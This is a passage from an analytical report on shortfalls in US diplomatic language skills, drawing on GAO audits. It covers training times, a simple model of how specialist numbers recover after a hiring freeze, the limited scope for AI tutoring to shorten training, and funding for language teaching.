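| Dari (Afghanistan) | 66% | 53% |
| Urdu (Pakistan) | 50% | 44% |
| Farsi (Iran) | 38% | 36% |

These percentages leave out empty posts, and including them changes the result. In 2008 the department had 3,599 posts that required a language and 2,260 qualified people in them. In 2016 it had 4,461 posts and 3,077 qualified people. The department had trained many people and had 817 more qualified officers, an increase of 36%. But it had also added 862 posts that required a language, so the number without a qualified officer rose slightly, from 1,339 to 1,384. GAO notes that the department's own evaluation in December 2018 found limited progress in filling the posts.

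The auditors also collected examples of how language skill affected diplomats' work. In China, a visa officer doubted an applicant's story and looked up his employer's website. The English version contained almost no information, but the Chinese version mentioned the company's work on ballistic missiles. Another diplomat said that his own Chinese, which met the department's standard, would not have been good enough to complete an all-night negotiation on cybersecurity. The colleague who completed it spoke Chinese half a grade better. In Cairo, press officers without enough Arabic could not follow the talk shows. These anecdotes come from people who value languages, but they describe things that a summary of the official English text would have left out.

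Officials blamed a lack of money first. An officer who spends two years learning Arabic leaves a post empty, so the department needs spare staff, called a training "float", to cover the work. The department had repeatedly asked for these staff but never received full funding for them. A wider staff shortage added to the problem. According to GAO's *Integrated Action Plan Could Enhance Efforts* (2019), 14% of overseas Foreign Service posts were vacant in 2008 and 2012, and 13% in 2018.

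Career rules made the training less worthwhile. The department normally limited a posting to two or three years and discouraged a second one in the same country, partly because it feared that officers would adopt the host country's point of view. It had also increased the number of one-year postings in countries with difficult languages, where an officer might study for two years to serve for one. In 2006 some officers told GAO that specialising in one region would hurt their chances of promotion.

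Security rules excluded some of the best speakers. In certain cases the department would not let Americans of Chinese or Russian descent serve in their ancestral country if they had relatives there. The concern was reasonable, since a foreign government can put pressure on a diplomat by threatening relatives. But officials in China and Korea told the auditors that following local social media properly required near-native fluency. The US Navy had faced the same choice in 1942 and entrusted its Japanese school to people whom the government was interning.

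### Current training times and a simple model

The State Department groups languages by how long an English speaker needs to reach general professional proficiency, which is level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. The times below come from GAO's 2017 audit and a list the State Department published on its website.

| Language | Full-time training |
|---|---|
| French, Spanish | 24 to 30 weeks |
| German | 36 weeks |
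| Russian, Ukrainian, Farsi, Dari, Urdu, Turkish | 44 weeks (1,100 class hours) |
| Arabic, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean | 88 weeks (2,200 class hours) |

The first 44 weeks of Arabic training take a beginner to level 2, enough for routine work and concrete subjects. The second 44, usually spent abroad, take the student to level 3, enough to discuss hypotheses, which is a large part of an analyst's work. Training beginners to replace the 13 Arabic and four Farsi speakers lost in the recent cuts would take about 25 person-years in the classroom, and the 17 replacements would still know little about the region.

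A simple model shows how such delays add up. Suppose an agency has *N* specialists and loses the same share of them every year. Then

*N*(next year) = (1 − attrition) × *N* + newly trained

A hypothetical agency with 100 specialists and 8% annual attrition needs eight new ones a year to maintain that number. If it hires nobody for five years, 66 remain (100 × 0.92⁵). It then resumes hiring, but recruits need three years to learn the language and the country, and the number falls to 51 (100 × 0.92⁸) in the meantime. If 12 newly trained specialists then arrive every year, the agency needs about eight more years to get back to roughly 100, which makes the recovery about eleven years long.

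If the office went back to training only eight specialists a year, it would never quite recover, because eight a year is just enough to replace the losses of a full office. It would have 75 specialists after eight years and 91 after twenty.

As with Britain's regional cadre, headcount is a poor measure of experience. When the agency gets back to about 100 specialists, only 26 of them will have been hired before the freeze, and none of the others will have more than eight years in the job. In an office that had always hired steadily, about half would have more than eight years.

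Real agencies differ from this model because their specialists do not all leave at the same rate, and because they can hire people who already speak the language, which shortens the wait. Hiring freezes do happen, though. One in 2017 cut the number of new entry-level Foreign Service officers from 366 to about 100, according to USGLC, a group that campaigns for spending on diplomacy and aid.

### Whether AI tutoring could shorten the wait

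Elizabeth Hill gave each group of eight students a fluent speaker who refused to switch to English, and an AI tutor could do the same for every student individually. It could also imitate a Mosul accent or repeat a sentence thirty times, at any hour. In the trials of AI tutors described earlier, some designs helped students learn to work without AI. But those trials lasted weeks or terms, and none followed adults through 44 weeks of Russian or 88 weeks of Arabic, so nobody knows how much time a tutor would save.

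Tape recorders, computers and online lessons do not seem to have shortened language training, which gives some reason for caution about expecting AI to do so. According to ADST, an archive of American diplomatic history, the State Department's early training in the hardest languages took six months in Washington, plus about another year for those who needed a higher level. That is about 78 weeks, compared with 88 now, although the department may have raised its standards in the meantime. An AI that can hold a conversation is a much bigger change than a tape recorder and may do better.

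The model gives an idea of how much difference faster training would make. Each row below changes one factor from the point when hiring resumes, with 66 specialists remaining.

| Change | Staff when the first recruits finish training | Years from the restart of hiring until the office has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | About 11 |
| Training takes two years instead of three | 56 | About 9½ |
| 16 specialists finish each year instead of 12 | 51 | About 8 |
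| Attrition falls from 8% to 5% | 57 | About 8 |

Cutting a year from the training would help less than training a third more people or persuading more of the existing staff to stay. AI tutoring might do the most good by letting each teacher take more students. If a teacher with AI could teach 16 students as well as a teacher now teaches 12, the agency would gain more than it would from the shorter course. Somebody would still have to pay for those 16 people while they studied, and the State Department has rarely found the money for that.

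A tutor can do little to shorten the rest of the three years. A new Iran analyst has to watch a budget pass, an election go wrong and a minister fall from favour before knowing what such events normally look like. Working through past crises can speed this up, but the analyst also needs contacts and time in the region, which AI has no obvious way to supply.

### Where the next learners and teachers will come from

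The model assumes that 12 suitable people will always come forward and that somebody can teach them. Machine translation might weaken both assumptions, because a student who can translate a menu with a phone or listen to a lecture in translation has less reason to spend four years on Arabic. *Lost in Translation* (2025), by the economists Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, compared American local labour markets and found that where people used Google Translate more, the number of translators grew more slowly and employers asked for foreign languages less often. This is fairly good evidence about jobs, but it does not measure how many students decided against a language as a result.

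Language enrolments at American colleges fell by about a sixth between 2016 and 2021, according to the Modern Language Association. That was before ChatGPT, though good machine translation was already free, and the period includes the pandemic. In 2010 Mercado was already complaining of a relative decline since the late 1960s, which he linked to colleges dropping their language requirements. Translation software can hardly have caused that decline. Korean enrolments rose by more than a third between 2016 and 2021, probably helped by the popularity of Korean music and television, so students evidently still learn a language when they enjoy the culture.

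Budget cuts are a more direct threat to the supply of teachers. In 2025 the US Education Department ended its grants for the university centres and fellowships that date back to the 1958 Act, a year early. It has since offered some money again. PolicyRisk's *Colleges Can Win Big to Teach Arabic Mandarin Swahili* (2026) summarises a June 2026 notice that invited universities to apply for up to $1.4 million each over four years to set up or improve such centres. A second notice, described in PolicyRisk's *Education Department Offers Grants for Language Exchange Programs* (2026), offered about $10.2 million for language teaching and exchanges.

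A centre would receive at most $350,000 a year, which might pay for a few lecturers and some of their students. The new money may keep many programmes going, but it will help less where a university has already let go of its only teacher of a rare language, who may have found other work by the time the grant arrives.

Other signs are mixed. The Defense Department's scholarship programme, NSEP, still pays students to learn languages that matter to national security in return for federal service, but it adds specialists only if agencies are hiring when the students graduate. California State University, Long Beach, which runs language courses under a related defence programme, planned intensive courses for the summer of 2027 only "if funding becomes available". The State Department's spending on contracts with language schools fell from $30.4 million to $19.2 million in the year to October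 2026, according to *Top State language schools contractors* (2026), a tally by the software vendor Sweetspot. The timing of a few large contracts could account for much of the fall, and a department with fewer new officers also needs fewer lessons.

Teachers are the hardest part of language training to restore. The US Navy was able to recruit 164 Japanese American teachers between 1942 and 1946 because a large community in the United States already spoke Japanese, and Britain later found its Russian teachers among exiles. For Mandarin, Arabic or Farsi, American agencies could still draw on large immigrant communities if their security rules allowed it. For a language with few speakers abroad, they would depend on a handful of university lecturers. AI tutors are also likely to be weakest in those languages, which have the least text and recorded speech to train on.
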